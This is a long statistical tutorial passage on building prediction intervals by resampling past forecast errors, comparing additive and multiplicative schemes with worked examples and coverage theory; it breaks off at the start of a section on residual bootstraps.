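# Bootstrap Prediction Intervals from Past Forecast Errors: Additive and Multiplicative Schemes

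## How past forecast errors become a prediction interval

A point forecast is a single number for a future quantity, such as next month's sales of a product. A prediction interval shows how uncertain that forecast is by giving a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 90%. Most textbook formulas for these intervals rely on a statistical model and assumptions about the shape of its errors. A simpler method needs only a record of earlier forecasts and the actual outcomes. It applies the errors of those forecasts to the new one. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, credit the idea to Williams and Goodman (1971).

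The additive scheme adds a past error to the new forecast, so an error of 30 units counts as 30 units again. The multiplicative scheme instead scales the new forecast by the past percentage error, so an error of 20% counts as 20% again. The two schemes give similar intervals when the new forecast is close to the usual size, but the intervals can differ a great deal when it is much larger or smaller.

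A prediction interval is a range for a future value, whereas a confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity such as an average. After thousands of rolls of a die, the confidence interval for its average, 3.5, is very narrow, but the next roll can still be anything from 1 to 6. Authors mix the two terms freely. For example, *VOLatility Archive for Realized Estimates (VOLARE)* (2026), on a data archive of financial volatility, uses both for the same range.

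Coverage is the share of future values that fall inside their prediction intervals. Randahl, Hjort and Williams (2026), in *pintervals*, show how to check it using predictions of voter turnout in US counties in 2016. They resampled the prediction errors from half the counties to build 90% intervals for the other half. The actual turnout fell inside the interval in 90.7% of those counties.

The horizon is the number of periods ahead being forecast, and prediction intervals usually widen as it grows. *Prediction intervals*, a chapter of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, gives an example using the Dow Jones share index. The index is at 3830, and the forecast is that it stays there. The 95% interval runs from 3787 to 3873 for the next trading day and from 3694 to 3966 for ten days ahead, which is about three times as wide.

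### Collecting the errors

An error here is the actual value minus the forecast, so a negative error means the forecast was too high. Forecasters can collect in-sample residuals or out-of-sample errors, which are not interchangeable. An in-sample residual is the actual value minus the model's fitted value at a data point used to fit the model. An out-of-sample error is the actual value minus the forecast at a point not used to fit the model.

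Every fitted model produces residuals, but they tend to be too small because they are measured on the same points used to fit the model. The difference from out-of-sample errors can be slight. In *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, another chapter of the same textbook, the root mean squared error (the typical size of an error) for one-day forecasts of the Dow Jones index is 22.5 for residuals and 22.7 for out-of-sample errors. That model estimates only one parameter, the average daily change. Models with more parameters can fit their data more closely, so the difference can be larger.

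Residuals can also fail to show bias. OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model* notes that they sum to zero in an ordinary linear regression with an intercept. This holds even if the model's later forecasts are biased. Out-of-sample errors need not sum to zero. If a model's forecasts have been 10 units too high on average, its past errors average −10, and an interval made from them shifts down by 10 units. Lee and Scholtes consider this a main attraction of the method, along with its use for forecasts from any source, including human judgement.

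An organisation that has kept its old forecasts can read the errors straight from its files. Everyone else has to recreate them, and the standard procedure is rolling-origin evaluation, in which the forecaster replays the past:

1. Choose a date in the past, the first origin, late enough that there are data to fit a model on. Set aside everything after it.
2. Fit the model to the data up to the origin and forecast *h* periods ahead.
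3. Compare that forecast with the value that actually came, and record both.
4. Move the origin forward one period and repeat, until the target date reaches the end of the data.

Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, recommends forecasting from many origins instead of one. A single split into old and new data is quicker, but an outlier or a sudden shift in the series just after the split can make a poor model look better than it is.

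Lee and Scholtes keep the fitting window at a fixed length *w*, dropping the oldest observation each time they add a new one. A series of *n* observations yields *n* − *w* − *h* + 1 errors at horizon *h*. Ten years of monthly data with a five-year window give 60 errors at a horizon of one month and 49 at a horizon of twelve. Each horizon needs its own collection of errors, since errors are normally smaller one month ahead than a year ahead. The R function *tsCV*, which Hyndman documents, therefore returns a table with one column per horizon.

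The window can also expand, keeping all the old data. *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) does this with monthly series of 324 observations, starting from an origin at month 72. Each origin needs a new fit, which adds computing time. For one series, forecasts from a fast method called Theta took 8.4 milliseconds, and the rolling-origin forecasts needed to collect its errors took 1.8 seconds. For ARIMA, a slower and very common family of models, the figures were 1.1 seconds and 3.3 minutes. The extra time hardly matters for a single series, but it may determine which method a retailer with a million products can use.

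### The additive and multiplicative schemes

The raw material is now a list of past forecasts *f* and actual values *y*, all at the same horizon, and a new forecast *f*_new. The additive scheme for a 90% interval is:

1. Compute each past error, *e* = *y* − *f*.
2. Draw one of these errors at random, call it *e*\*, and form *f*_new + *e*\*.
3. Put the error back and draw again, perhaps a thousand times.
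4. Sort the results. The 5th and 95th percentiles are the limits of the interval.

The multiplicative scheme follows the same steps with ratios:

1. Compute each past ratio of actual to forecast, *r* = *y* / *f*.
2. Draw one of these ratios at random, call it *r*\*, and form *f*_new × *r*\*.
3. Put the ratio back and draw again, as often as before.
4. Sort the results and take the same two percentiles.

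The bootstrap draws repeatedly, with replacement, from observed values. *Robust Nonparametric Distribution Forecast with Backtest-Based Bootstrap and Adaptive Residual Selection* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Amazon, describes both the additive and multiplicative schemes. In its version of the multiplicative scheme, the new forecast is multiplied by one plus the relative error, (*y* − *f*) / *f*. This is the same as multiplying by *y* / *f*, since the relative error equals *y* / *f* − 1.

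The choice of denominator changes the values that past errors produce when applied to a new forecast. Forecasters usually calculate percentage errors by dividing by the actual value instead of the forecast, and Wang and colleagues allow this as an option. Suppose a past forecast was 100 and the actual value was 80. Dividing the error by the forecast gives −20%, and applying −20% to a new forecast of 100 gives 80 again. Dividing by the actual value gives −25%, which turns the new forecast into 75 instead of the 80 that occurred.

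The multiplicative scheme also needs forecasts above zero, on a scale where zero means "none", such as sales or prices. It does not work for temperatures in Celsius, because a forecast of 1 degree and an outcome of 3 would count as a 200% error.

*VOLARE* uses both schemes. For one family of volatility models, it adds quantiles of the in-sample residuals to the forecast, and for another, it multiplies the forecast by them.

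### A worked example

Take ten past forecasts, listed here from the worst overestimate to the worst underestimate in relative terms:

| Forecast | Actual | Error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | −20 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 170 | −30 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 45 | −5 | 0.90 |
| 240 | 228 | −12 | 0.95 |
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 150 | 150 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 63 | +3 | 1.05 |
| 200 | 220 | +20 | 1.10 |
| 120 | 138 | +18 | 1.15 |
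| 100 | 120 | +20 | 1.20 |

The errors run from −30 to +20 and the ratios from 0.80 to 1.20. With the smallest and largest of each as limits, new forecasts of various sizes get these intervals:

| New forecast | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 370 to 420 | 320 to 480 |
| 125 | 95 to 145 | 100 to 150 |
| 40 | 10 to 60 | 32 to 48 |
| 20 | −10 to 40 | 16 to 24 |

The additive interval is 50 units wide at every forecast, while the multiplicative interval's width is 0.4 times the forecast. The widths are equal at a forecast of 125, close to the average past forecast of 130. Even there, the two intervals are offset by 5 units, because the largest error in units (−30) came from a forecast of 200 and the largest relative errors came from forecasts of 100.

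When the forecast is far from 125, the interval depends heavily on the choice of scheme. For a forecast of 400, the multiplicative interval is more than three times as wide as the additive one. For a forecast of 20, the additive interval has a lower limit of −10, which is impossible if the quantity is sales. The past forecasts in the list all lie between 50 and 240, so both schemes are extrapolating at 20 and 400, and the list alone is not enough to determine which is right.

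Ten errors are also very few. Suppose the ten old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Then the new error is equally likely to take any of the eleven ranks, and it falls outside the old range only if it is the smallest or the largest. The old range therefore has a coverage of 9/11, or about 82%, but with ten errors the formula in Lee and Scholtes uses this range for a nominal 90% interval. With 100 errors, the formula gives a coverage of about 89%. Zaborowski and colleagues instead interpolate between neighbouring errors, which would raise the additive lower limit for a forecast of 400 from 370 to 374.5.

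### When the drawing matters

For a single one-step-ahead forecast from a fixed model, the random drawing adds nothing. In the example, each of the ten errors turns up in about a tenth of the draws, so the lowest tenth of the simulated values all equal *f*_new − 30, and so does the 5th percentile. The forecaster can instead add the quantiles of the past errors directly to the forecast. Wang and colleagues point this out for what they call direct forecasts, which predict the target date without forecasting the steps in between, and Zaborowski and colleagues define their version of the method this way.

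The limits of single-month intervals can't simply be added to get an interval for a total. Suppose a planner needs the total of two months, each with a forecast of 100, and the errors of the two months are independent. Adding the two lower limits and the two upper limits gives 140 to 240, but both errors are −30 only once in a hundred times. Drawing pairs of errors and adding them puts the middle 90% of totals between about 158 and 238. This range is noticeably narrower and can't be read off the list of single errors. If errors persist from one month to the next, the independent draws are wrong and the range is too narrow.

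Past errors can also be used to build intervals for the many models that forecast only one step ahead and then treat that forecast as data for the next step. The textbook chapter *Prediction intervals* simulates a path by adding a drawn error to the first forecast, treating the result as an observation, forecasting the second step from it, adding another drawn error, and so on. After many paths, the percentiles at each horizon give the intervals. For the Dow Jones index ten days ahead, this produced a 95% interval of 3687 to 3961, close to the 3694 to 3966 from the formula that assumes normally distributed errors. *Bootstrapped prediction interval estimation*, published in the Economic Bulletin of the treasury of Victoria, Australia, starts from the same method and extends it to systems that combine iterated and direct forecasts.

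Resampling can also account for uncertainty in the model itself. This is usually done by repeatedly simulating an alternative past, refitting the model to it and forecasting. A forecaster who starts from out-of-sample errors needs this less, because the model was refitted at every origin and the recorded errors already include the mistakes in each fit. It matters more for a forecaster who starts from a single fit. For models that forecast a series from its own past values, *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap* (2023) takes an intermediate approach, computing each residual from a fit that leaves out that observation.

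### Judging the result

Coverage, the share of actual values that fall inside the prediction intervals, is not enough to show that the intervals are useful. A method that gives an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time has exactly 90% coverage, but its intervals are useless. Forecasters therefore also look at width. Among intervals with the right coverage, narrower ones are more informative, but a narrow interval with poor coverage is overconfident.

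Average coverage can also look correct when intervals are too wide for small forecasts and too narrow for large ones, because the two problems can cancel out. Computing coverage separately for forecasts of similar size reveals both problems, but leaves fewer cases for each estimate.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) combines closeness and spread in one number, and lower is better. It rates the whole forecast distribution, which for a bootstrap is the full set of simulated values, against the outcome *y*:

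CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|

Here *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution and E is the average. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between the draws, so that a forecaster who reports real uncertainty is not penalized in full for the spread. The score is proper, meaning that, on average, no forecast distribution scores better than the true one (*The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation for the scoringrules software library). Exaggerating or hiding uncertainty therefore cannot improve the score in the long run.

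In the ten-forecast example, suppose the new forecast is 40 and the outcome is 45. The additive draws (10 to 60) have a CRPS of 5.2 and the multiplicative draws (32 to 48) have a CRPS of 3.0, where lower is better. The CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error, which is 5, so the additive draws score slightly worse than the point forecast alone. If the outcome is 15 instead, the additive draws score 16.4 and the multiplicative draws 22.2. A single outcome is weak evidence for either scheme, so comparing them requires averaging the CRPS over many outcomes.

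CRPS has the same units as the data, so in an average of raw scores, a series with values in the millions would dominate one with values in the tens. Zaborowski and colleagues therefore divide each method's score on a series by a standard benchmark's score on the same series, then take the geometric mean of the ratios.

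## When additive and multiplicative intervals have the right coverage

An interval made from past errors works to the extent that the new error resembles the old ones. In the worked example, the range of the ten old errors covers the new error with probability 9/11 if the errors are exchangeable, because the new error is then equally likely to take any of the eleven ranks.

The same counting works for a list of any length. With *n* past errors and no ties, the range from the *r*-th smallest to the *s*-th smallest has a coverage of

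(*s* − *r*) / (*n* + 1)

The formula needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. With 19 past errors, the full range has coverage of 18/20, or 90%. A 95% interval needs at least 39 past errors. Randahl and colleagues use the same rank argument to explain conformal prediction, a family of methods that builds intervals from the ranks of past errors. The usual version ranks absolute errors and puts the same margin on both sides of the forecast. With 99 past errors, the margin for 90% coverage is the 90th smallest absolute error, because the new absolute error has a 90/100 probability of being no larger than that.

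These probabilities are averages over all the lists of past errors a forecaster might have collected, but a real forecaster has only one list. If the errors are independent, the true coverage of the range from the smallest to the largest of ten errors has a mean of 82% across lists and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. With 100 errors and the Lee and Scholtes formula, the mean is 89% and the standard deviation is 3 points. So even the right scheme can give a poor interval when the list is short.

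### Exchangeable errors and exchangeable ratios

The same argument applies to ratios. If ten past ratios and the new ratio are exchangeable, the new one lies between the smallest and largest past ratios with probability 9/11, so the multiplicative interval has that coverage.

Both schemes have the right average coverage if the pairs of forecast and actual are exchangeable, including the new pair, whose actual value is not yet known. Any number calculated in the same way from each pair is then exchangeable too, so *y* − *f* and *y* / *f* both are, whatever form the noise takes. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) makes this point for conformal methods, where the coverage guarantee still holds after each absolute error is divided by an estimate of its typical size. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) adds the condition that the divisor must be positive and depend only on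 information available before the outcome, which is true of a positive forecast.

For both intervals to have the right coverage, the new forecast generally has to be a typical draw from the same pool as the past forecasts. A forecast of 400 is not typical when the past forecasts run from 50 to 240. In that case, the additive interval has the right coverage if the errors keep the same distribution as the forecast level changes, and the multiplicative interval does if the ratios keep theirs. Outside trivial cases, these conditions can't both hold. If the ratios always fall between 0.8 and 1.2, with the same distribution at every level, an error of 80 can occur at a forecast of 400 but not at a forecast of 100.

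### The Lee–Scholtes theorem

Errors recorded over time are seldom exchangeable. If sales are unusually high one month, that month's error is positive. The next few forecasts use that high value and are higher as a result, so their errors tend to be negative. Barber and Pananjady showed in *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) that errors of forecasts that use past values can fail to be exchangeable even when the data are exchangeable.

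Lee and Scholtes prove a result that does without exchangeability. Their conditions are:

- The data are stationary and ergodic. "Stationary" means that a stretch of the series has the same joint distribution whenever it begins. "Ergodic" means, roughly, that one long enough history shows everything the process can do, so averages over time settle at the process's true averages.
- Each forecast uses only the latest *w* observations, with *w* fixed.
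- The distribution of the errors is smooth, with a positive and finite density, near the two quantiles that become the limits.

Under these conditions, the quantiles of the past errors converge to the quantiles of the error distribution as the series gets longer, so the additive interval's average coverage converges to the stated probability.

With a fixed window, every error is the same function of the outcome and the *w* observations used for the forecast, so the errors are stationary and ergodic whenever the series is. The share of past errors below any given value therefore converges to the true probability, and under the smoothness condition the quantiles converge too. Correlation between errors slows this convergence but does not prevent it.

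Correct coverage does not require any condition on the forecasting model. If a forecaster always forecasts 100, the errors are the data minus 100, and adding their quantiles back to 100 gives the ordinary quantiles of the data. The resulting interval is wide but has the right average coverage. A poor model makes the interval wider. If the unpredictable noise has a standard deviation of 3 and the forecasts vary around the best possible forecast with an independent standard deviation of 4, the errors have a standard deviation of 5, and the interval is two thirds wider than a perfect model's.

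The proof also works for the multiplicative scheme. As long as the forecasts stay above zero, the ratio *y* / *f* is also a fixed function of the outcome and the window, so the quantiles of past ratios converge in the same way. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer one scheme over the other.

#### Why the window must be fixed

With an expanding window, the function that produces the errors changes at every origin. Lee and Scholtes point out that the part of each error that comes from estimating the model's parameters shrinks as data accumulate. The old errors therefore reflect a less accurately estimated model than the one making the new forecast.

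For example, suppose the values are independent with variance σ² and the forecast is the average of all *m* values so far. The error variance is σ²(1 + 1/*m*), which is 1.1σ² after ten observations and 1.01σ² after a hundred. The early errors have a standard deviation about 4% larger than the late ones, so an interval that pools them is slightly too wide. If the forecast averages only the last 30 values, the error variance is σ²(1 + 1/30) at every origin.

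In this case the expanding window complicates the proof more than it harms the interval, because the extra variance fades and the average coverage still ends up right. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) extends its guarantees for rolling windows to forecasters that use the whole history, provided that the forecasts stay close to those of some rolling window. The problem is more serious when the full history and the recent window give quite different forecasts, as with a model that has many parameters and a short history, or a series whose behaviour has changed.

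#### How much dependence costs in a short series

The theorem describes what happens as the series becomes infinitely long. Barber and Pananjady give a bound for a finite series. They study the conformal interval for a forecasting rule chosen in advance that uses the last *L* observations. For a stationary series of *n* observations, its coverage falls short of the stated probability by at most

(τ + *L*) / (*n* − *L* + 1) + 2β(τ)

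for whichever gap τ makes the sum smallest. β(τ) measures how strongly values more than τ periods apart depend on each other. If the rule uses no past values, the dependence vanishes beyond five periods and there are 100 past errors, the loss is at most 5/101. A nominal 90% interval then has a coverage of at least 85%. If the rule uses the last 12 values and there are still 100 errors, the most it can lose is 17 points.

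The bound is much less useful for a model that is refitted on a long window, because such a model counts as a rule that uses every observation in the window. With ten years of monthly data and a five-year window, the formula allows a coverage loss of 60/61, so it guarantees nothing. Simulations by Lee and Scholtes indicate that actual losses are usually far smaller. But for rules that use no past values, Barber and Pananjady construct series on which a 90% interval loses almost a quarter of what the bound allows.

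#### What stationarity rules out

Few business series are stationary, so Lee and Scholtes advise forecasters to remove trend and seasonality first, for example by differencing (forecasting the change from one period to the next instead of the value). This step can commit a forecaster to an additive or multiplicative scheme without their noticing. Suppose sales grow by a random percentage each month, and the percentages are stationary. The monthly changes in units grow along with sales, so differencing the raw series gives errors that keep growing, and the past errors are too small for the new forecast. The changes in the logarithm of sales are stationary, so a forecaster who works with logarithms gets stationary errors, which correspond to ratios on the original scale.

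Even with stationary data, the theorem guarantees coverage only on average over all the situations the series passes through, because the forecaster pools errors from quiet and busy periods and from low and high forecasts. Lee and Scholtes call this the method's major limitation. They add that a model with the correct average at every value of its predictors would also give correct intervals at each value. This is true only if the spread of the errors is also constant, and the next calculation shows what happens when it isn't.

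### Noise that grows with the level

Noise whose typical size changes with the level, over time or with some other condition is called heteroscedastic. A simple model for the first case is

*y* = *f* + *c* *f*^γ *Z*

where *Z* is a standard normal variable, *c* sets the overall size of the noise and γ (gamma) sets how quickly the noise grows with the forecast. At γ = 0 the noise has the same size in units at every level. At γ = 1 it is a constant percentage of the forecast. At γ = ½ it grows with the square root, as it does for counts of independent events. If customers arrive independently, a shop that expects 100 of them has a standard deviation of 10, or 10%, while a shop that expects 400 has a standard deviation of 20, or 5%.

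Now suppose the forecaster has a long record of errors, all from forecasts of size *f*₀, and makes a new forecast of size *f*. Let *z* be the normal quantile for the interval, 1.645 for 90%. The coverage of each scheme follows in a few steps:

1. At *f*₀ the errors have a standard deviation of *c* *f*₀^γ, so the additive interval is the forecast plus or minus *z* *c* *f*₀^γ.
2. At *f* the new error is *c* *f*^γ *Z*. It stays inside the additive interval if |*Z*| ≤ *z* (*f*₀/*f*)^γ.
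3. The multiplicative scheme records relative errors with a standard deviation of *c* *f*₀^(γ−1) and scales them by the new forecast, so its interval is *f* plus or minus *f* *z* *c* *f*₀^(γ−1).
4. Dividing by the new standard deviation, *c* *f*^γ, shows that the outcome falls inside the multiplicative interval if |*Z*| ≤ *z* (*f*/*f*₀)^(1−γ).

The constant *c* cancels, so only γ and the ratio of the two levels matter. *Predicting Current Outcomes From Historical Survey Data With Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) similarly divides a fixed margin by the local standard deviation to get a conformal interval's coverage at a given point.

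For a nominal 90% interval, the formulas give these coverages:

| New forecast | Scheme | Constant noise (γ = 0) | Count-like noise (γ = ½) | Proportional noise (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ *f*₀ | Additive | 90% | 98% | 99.9% |
| ½ *f*₀ | Multiplicative | 59% | 75.5% | 90% |
| 2 *f*₀ | Additive | 90% | 75.5% | 59% |
| 2 *f*₀ | Multiplicative | 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 4 *f*₀ | Additive | 90% | 59% | 32% |
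| 4 *f*₀ | Multiplicative | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% |

Each scheme gives exactly the right coverage for one kind of noise but can be badly wrong for the other. When γ lies between 0 and 1, the additive interval is too narrow above the usual level and too wide below it, while the multiplicative interval is too wide above and too narrow below. The additive scheme is therefore riskier for a planner worried about running out of stock at a seasonal peak, and the multiplicative scheme is riskier for someone worried about a collapse in sales at a small shop.

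When noise is count-like (γ = ½), the additive interval at twice the usual level is too narrow by a factor of √2, and the multiplicative interval is too wide by the same factor. In the worked example, both intervals were 50 units wide at a forecast of 125, but at 400 the additive interval was still 50 wide and the multiplicative interval was 160. If the noise is count-like and the width is right at 125, the right width at 400 is about 89. In proportional terms, the additive width is closer to the right one when γ is below ½, and the multiplicative width is closer when γ is above ½.

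Gamma can also exceed 1, for example when large forecasts come mostly from promotions with unpredictable results. The multiplicative interval is then too narrow at high levels as well, with 75.5% coverage at γ = 1.5 and twice the usual level. There is no reason to expect one value of γ to suit a whole company. Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026), in *Safety stock calculation with heteroscedastic, autocorrelated and non-normal forecast errors*, found that the link between forecast size and error variance differed among 153 consumer products.

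#### How much the normal distribution matters

The pattern in the table comes from the width of the interval relative to the noise, so it doesn't depend on the normal distribution, but the exact figures assume normal noise. For example, when noise is proportional to the level, the additive interval is half as wide as it should be at twice the usual level. Its coverage is then 59% with normal noise, 68% with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and 45% with uniform noise, where every value within fixed limits is equally likely. Real forecast errors often have heavy tails, so actual coverage may be somewhat higher than 59%, but even 68% is poor for a 90% interval.

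A general theorem by Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, covers all these shapes. Suppose *y* = μ + σε, where the average μ and the spread σ may vary from case to case and ε always has the same distribution. Errors divided by σ then have the same distribution in every case, so intervals built from them have the right coverage within any group of cases that the forecaster can define in advance. Dividing by any constant multiple of σ works just as well. The multiplicative scheme divides by the forecast, which works whether the noise is 10% or 40% of the forecast, because σ is a constant multiple of the forecast in either case. The additive scheme leaves the errors undivided, which is right if σ never changes.

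The theorem also allows for biased forecasts, as long as the bias is proportional to σ. If noise is proportional to the level and a forecaster is always 10% too high, the ratios are centred below 1 by the same amount at every level, so the multiplicative interval corrects for the bias. If the forecaster is instead always 10 units too high, past forecasts of 100 give ratios centred on 0.9. At a new forecast of 400, the multiplicative scheme moves the centre of the interval down by 40 units when it should move it by 10.

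### Average coverage and coverage at a given level

Average coverage can hide these failures. Suppose half of all forecasts are 100 and half are 200, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 10% of the forecast. An additive interval uses the same margin for both, and that margin has to be about 26 units to give 90% coverage overall. Coverage is then 99% at a forecast of 100, where the standard deviation is 10, and 81% at a forecast of 200, where it is 20.

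With proportional noise, the multiplicative interval has margins of about 16 units at the low level and 33 at the high one, and its coverage is 90% at both. It is also about 6% narrower on average, because it is no wider than necessary at the low level. With constant noise, the additive interval has 90% coverage at both levels, while a multiplicative interval with 90% coverage overall has 81% at the low level and 99% at the high one. If the noise is proportional and a new forecast is 400, the additive margin of 26 units gives 49% coverage. Checking past coverage would not have revealed this problem, because no past forecasts were at that level.

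Dewolf and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with many different levels. They generated normal data with a standard deviation of a tenth of the mean and built 90% conformal intervals, using 20 test sets of 1,000 cases each. Intervals from unscaled absolute errors covered 90.5% of cases overall, but 95.1% in the low-noise third, 90.4% in the middle third and 85.6% in the high-noise third. When they divided the errors by the true standard deviation, coverage in the thirds was 90.5%, 90.2% and 89.8%. Because the standard deviation is proportional to the mean here, the second method is a multiplicative scheme with equal margins on both sides.

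The gap is smaller than the one between 99% and 81% in the two-level example because most of the simulated levels were closer together. The gap is larger in another of their examples, where two groups of cases have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, and a single 80% interval contains all of the first group and 60% of the second.

Checking coverage within groups of cases can miss faults if the groups are badly chosen. Dewolf and colleagues repeated the simulation with a deliberately wrong estimate of the noise and used that estimate to form the three groups. The unscaled intervals had a coverage of 90.5% in every group, because each group mixed low-noise cases, where coverage was too high, with high-noise cases, where it was too low. Grouping by the size of the forecast avoids this problem because the forecaster knows the forecast exactly, but it will not reveal differences in noise that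 are unrelated to the forecast.

Without any assumption about the noise, a forecaster can guarantee the right coverage within each of a few broad groups of forecasts by keeping a separate list of errors for each group, provided every list has enough errors. Such a guarantee isn't possible in a useful form for each exact value of the forecast. He and Yang note that requiring it without assumptions on the distribution can force the intervals to be so wide that they are uninformative. Past data contain few cases, or none, at exactly the new level, so the forecaster has to assume something about how errors at other levels relate to errors at that one. The additive scheme assumes that errors in units are alike at all levels, and the multiplicative scheme assumes that ratios are alike.

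### Ratios, logarithms and percentages of the actual

Many forecasters model the logarithm of a series and take their errors on that scale. Resampling those errors is equivalent to the multiplicative scheme. The log error is log *y* − log *f* = log(*y*/*f*), so adding a resampled log error to the logarithm of the new forecast and then taking the exponential gives *f*_new × *r*\*, as in the multiplicative scheme. Logarithms preserve order, so the percentiles also agree, except when software interpolates between two neighbouring errors. For example, halfway between ratios of 0.80 and 0.85 is 0.825 on the ordinary scale and 0.8246 on the log scale.

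This equivalence helps explain why multiplicative intervals are often lopsided. With a forecast of 100, log errors of −0.2 and +0.2 give limits of 82 and 122. Chatfield (1998), in another chapter called *Prediction intervals*, observes that annual economic series that can't be negative and grow steadily tend to have right-skewed errors. Taking logs usually makes them more symmetric. He adds that a 95% interval for the logarithm is still a 95% interval when converted back to the original units, because the outcome lies between the limits on one scale exactly when it does on the other.

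If the log errors are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the ratios have a median of 1 but a mean of about 1.046. A point forecast made on the log scale and converted back is then too low on average. When it is 100, the outcomes average about 104.6. Resampling the ratios corrects this automatically, because the simulated values also average about 104.6.

A mean ratio other than one moves the centre of the simulated distribution in proportion to the forecast, so a mean ratio of 0.95 lowers a forecast of 400 by 20 units and a forecast of 40 by 2. A mean error other than zero moves the centre by the same number of units for every forecast. In the worked example, the ten errors average −0.6 and the ten ratios average 1, so the additive scheme lowers the centre slightly and the multiplicative scheme leaves it unchanged. Keeping the shift makes sense if the bias will continue.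 If one exceptional event caused the bias, the forecaster can remove the shift by subtracting the mean from the errors, or dividing the ratios by their mean, before resampling.

#### Converting percentages of the actual

In *Percentage Error* (2009), Green and Tashman surveyed forecasters about which denominator to use for percentage errors. According to SAS's *The Argument for Max(Forecast,Actual)* (2010), 56% of respondents favoured the actual value, 15% the forecast and 29% something else, although the survey wasn't scientific.

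Records that use the actual remain usable if the forecaster inverts them correctly. Let *p* = (*y* − *f*) / *y*. Solving for *y* gives

*y* = *f* / (1 − *p*)

This recovers the actual of 80 in the earlier example, where the shortcut *f* × (1 + *p*) gave 75. The shortcut replaces the true ratio *r* = *y*/*f* with 2 − 1/*r*, which is too low by (*r* − 1)²/*r*. The gap is 0.05 at a ratio of 0.8 and 0.5 at a ratio of 2. With a forecast of 100, the shortcut turns an outcome of 200 into 150 and an outcome of 40, for which *p* is −150%, into −50. The gap is slight for small errors, but both limits of a wide interval end up too low, and the lower one may be negative.

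Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, describe the asymmetry behind this. Errors measured as percentages of the actual value can't exceed 100% when the forecast is too low, but they have no limit when it is too high. Their average therefore penalizes high forecasts more than low ones, and their quantiles differ from those of the ratios that the multiplicative scheme needs.

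#### Forecasts near zero

Ratios become erratic when past forecasts are close to zero. If a product had a forecast of 1 and sold 10, the ratio is 10, which turns a new forecast of 200 into 2,000. With only ten ratios on the list, this one sets the upper limit for every new forecast, although it comes from an error of just 9 units. Errors measured as percentages of the actual are undefined when the actual is zero and can be huge when it is small, so SAS's *tumbling dice* (2011) warns against them for products that sell only occasionally.

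An outcome of zero does less visible harm to ratios, since 0/*f* is 0, but it can still make the interval misleading. If a product's expected sales are 2 a week and customers arrive independently, it sells nothing in about 13.5% of weeks. Pooling enough of these weeks with those of a popular product makes the 5th percentile of the ratios 0. The multiplicative interval for a forecast of 500 then starts at zero, although a week without sales is practically impossible at that level. On the log scale the calculation fails, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

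The multiplicative scheme is meaningless for quantities that can change sign, such as profits or trade balances. Suppose a firm forecast a loss of 2 million and made a profit of 4 million. The ratio of outcome to forecast is −2. Applied to a forecast profit of 100 million, it gives a loss of 200 million, even though the past outcome was better than forecast. The additive scheme avoids this problem because it adds the past error of 6 million to the new forecast, giving a profit of 106 million.

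### Noise that varies with time or the calendar

The additive scheme doesn't adjust the interval's width, and the multiplicative scheme adjusts it only for the size of the forecast, so neither accounts for noise that depends on something else. For example, a product might have a forecast of 100 every month and errors with a standard deviation of 20 in December and 5 in every other month. Since the forecast never changes, the two schemes produce the same interval. A margin of 9.7 units gives 90% coverage over the year, but about 95% in the ordinary months and 37% in December.

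The multiplicative scheme can do well here by luck. If December forecasts were four times as high as those for other months, noise four times as large would be proportional to the level, and the ratios would have the same spread all year. Level and season often rise together like this in retail data, so a forecaster who sees larger errors at the peak can't tell from the peak alone which one causes them. The distinction matters when the level rises without the season changing, for instance when growth brings an ordinary month up to last December's level.

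*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes volatility clustering in daily stock returns, where turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days and calm days follow calm ones. Errors collected in a calm period give an interval that is too narrow for the turbulent period after it, even if the forecasts are unbiased. Such a series can still be stationary, because calm and turbulence keep coming back in the same proportions. The Lee–Scholtes theorem then holds, and with a long enough record the average coverage is right. But the misses cluster in turbulent periods, when the interval matters most. Chatfield thinks intervals should be fairly narrow in stable times and wider in volatile ones, and that requires an estimate of the current size of the errors, which neither scheme makes.

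A lasting change is worse because even the average coverage fails. Stocker and colleagues give the example of a website whose traffic triples for good after a viral video on 1 December. Errors from January to November are a poor guide to later errors, because the model's forecasts are now far too low. Suppose the model still forecasts 1,000 visitors a day while 3,000 arrive. The error of +2,000 is far larger than any in the additive list, and the ratio of 3 far larger than any in the multiplicative list. Rescaling by the forecast doesn't help, because the forecast hasn't changed. They think weak dependence between errors harms coverage only mildly, and that shifts of this kind are the real problem.

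## Bootstraps that resample a fitted model's residuals

To collect out-of-sample errors, a forecaster has to hold back part of the series and refit the model at every past date. Residuals take no extra work, since a single fit to 20 observations gives 20 of them. Statisticians have resampled residuals to make prediction intervals since the 1980s. But residuals are smaller than forecast errors, and most of the procedures in this section are meant to correct for the difference.

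### Why residuals are too small

For linear regression, the difference has an exact formula. Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of *p* predictors, including the intercept, plus independent noise with variance σ². Least squares estimates the weights from *n* observations. The leverage *h* of a data point is how much its fitted value rises when its observed value rises by one unit. It lies between 0 and 1 and averages *p*/*n* over the data.

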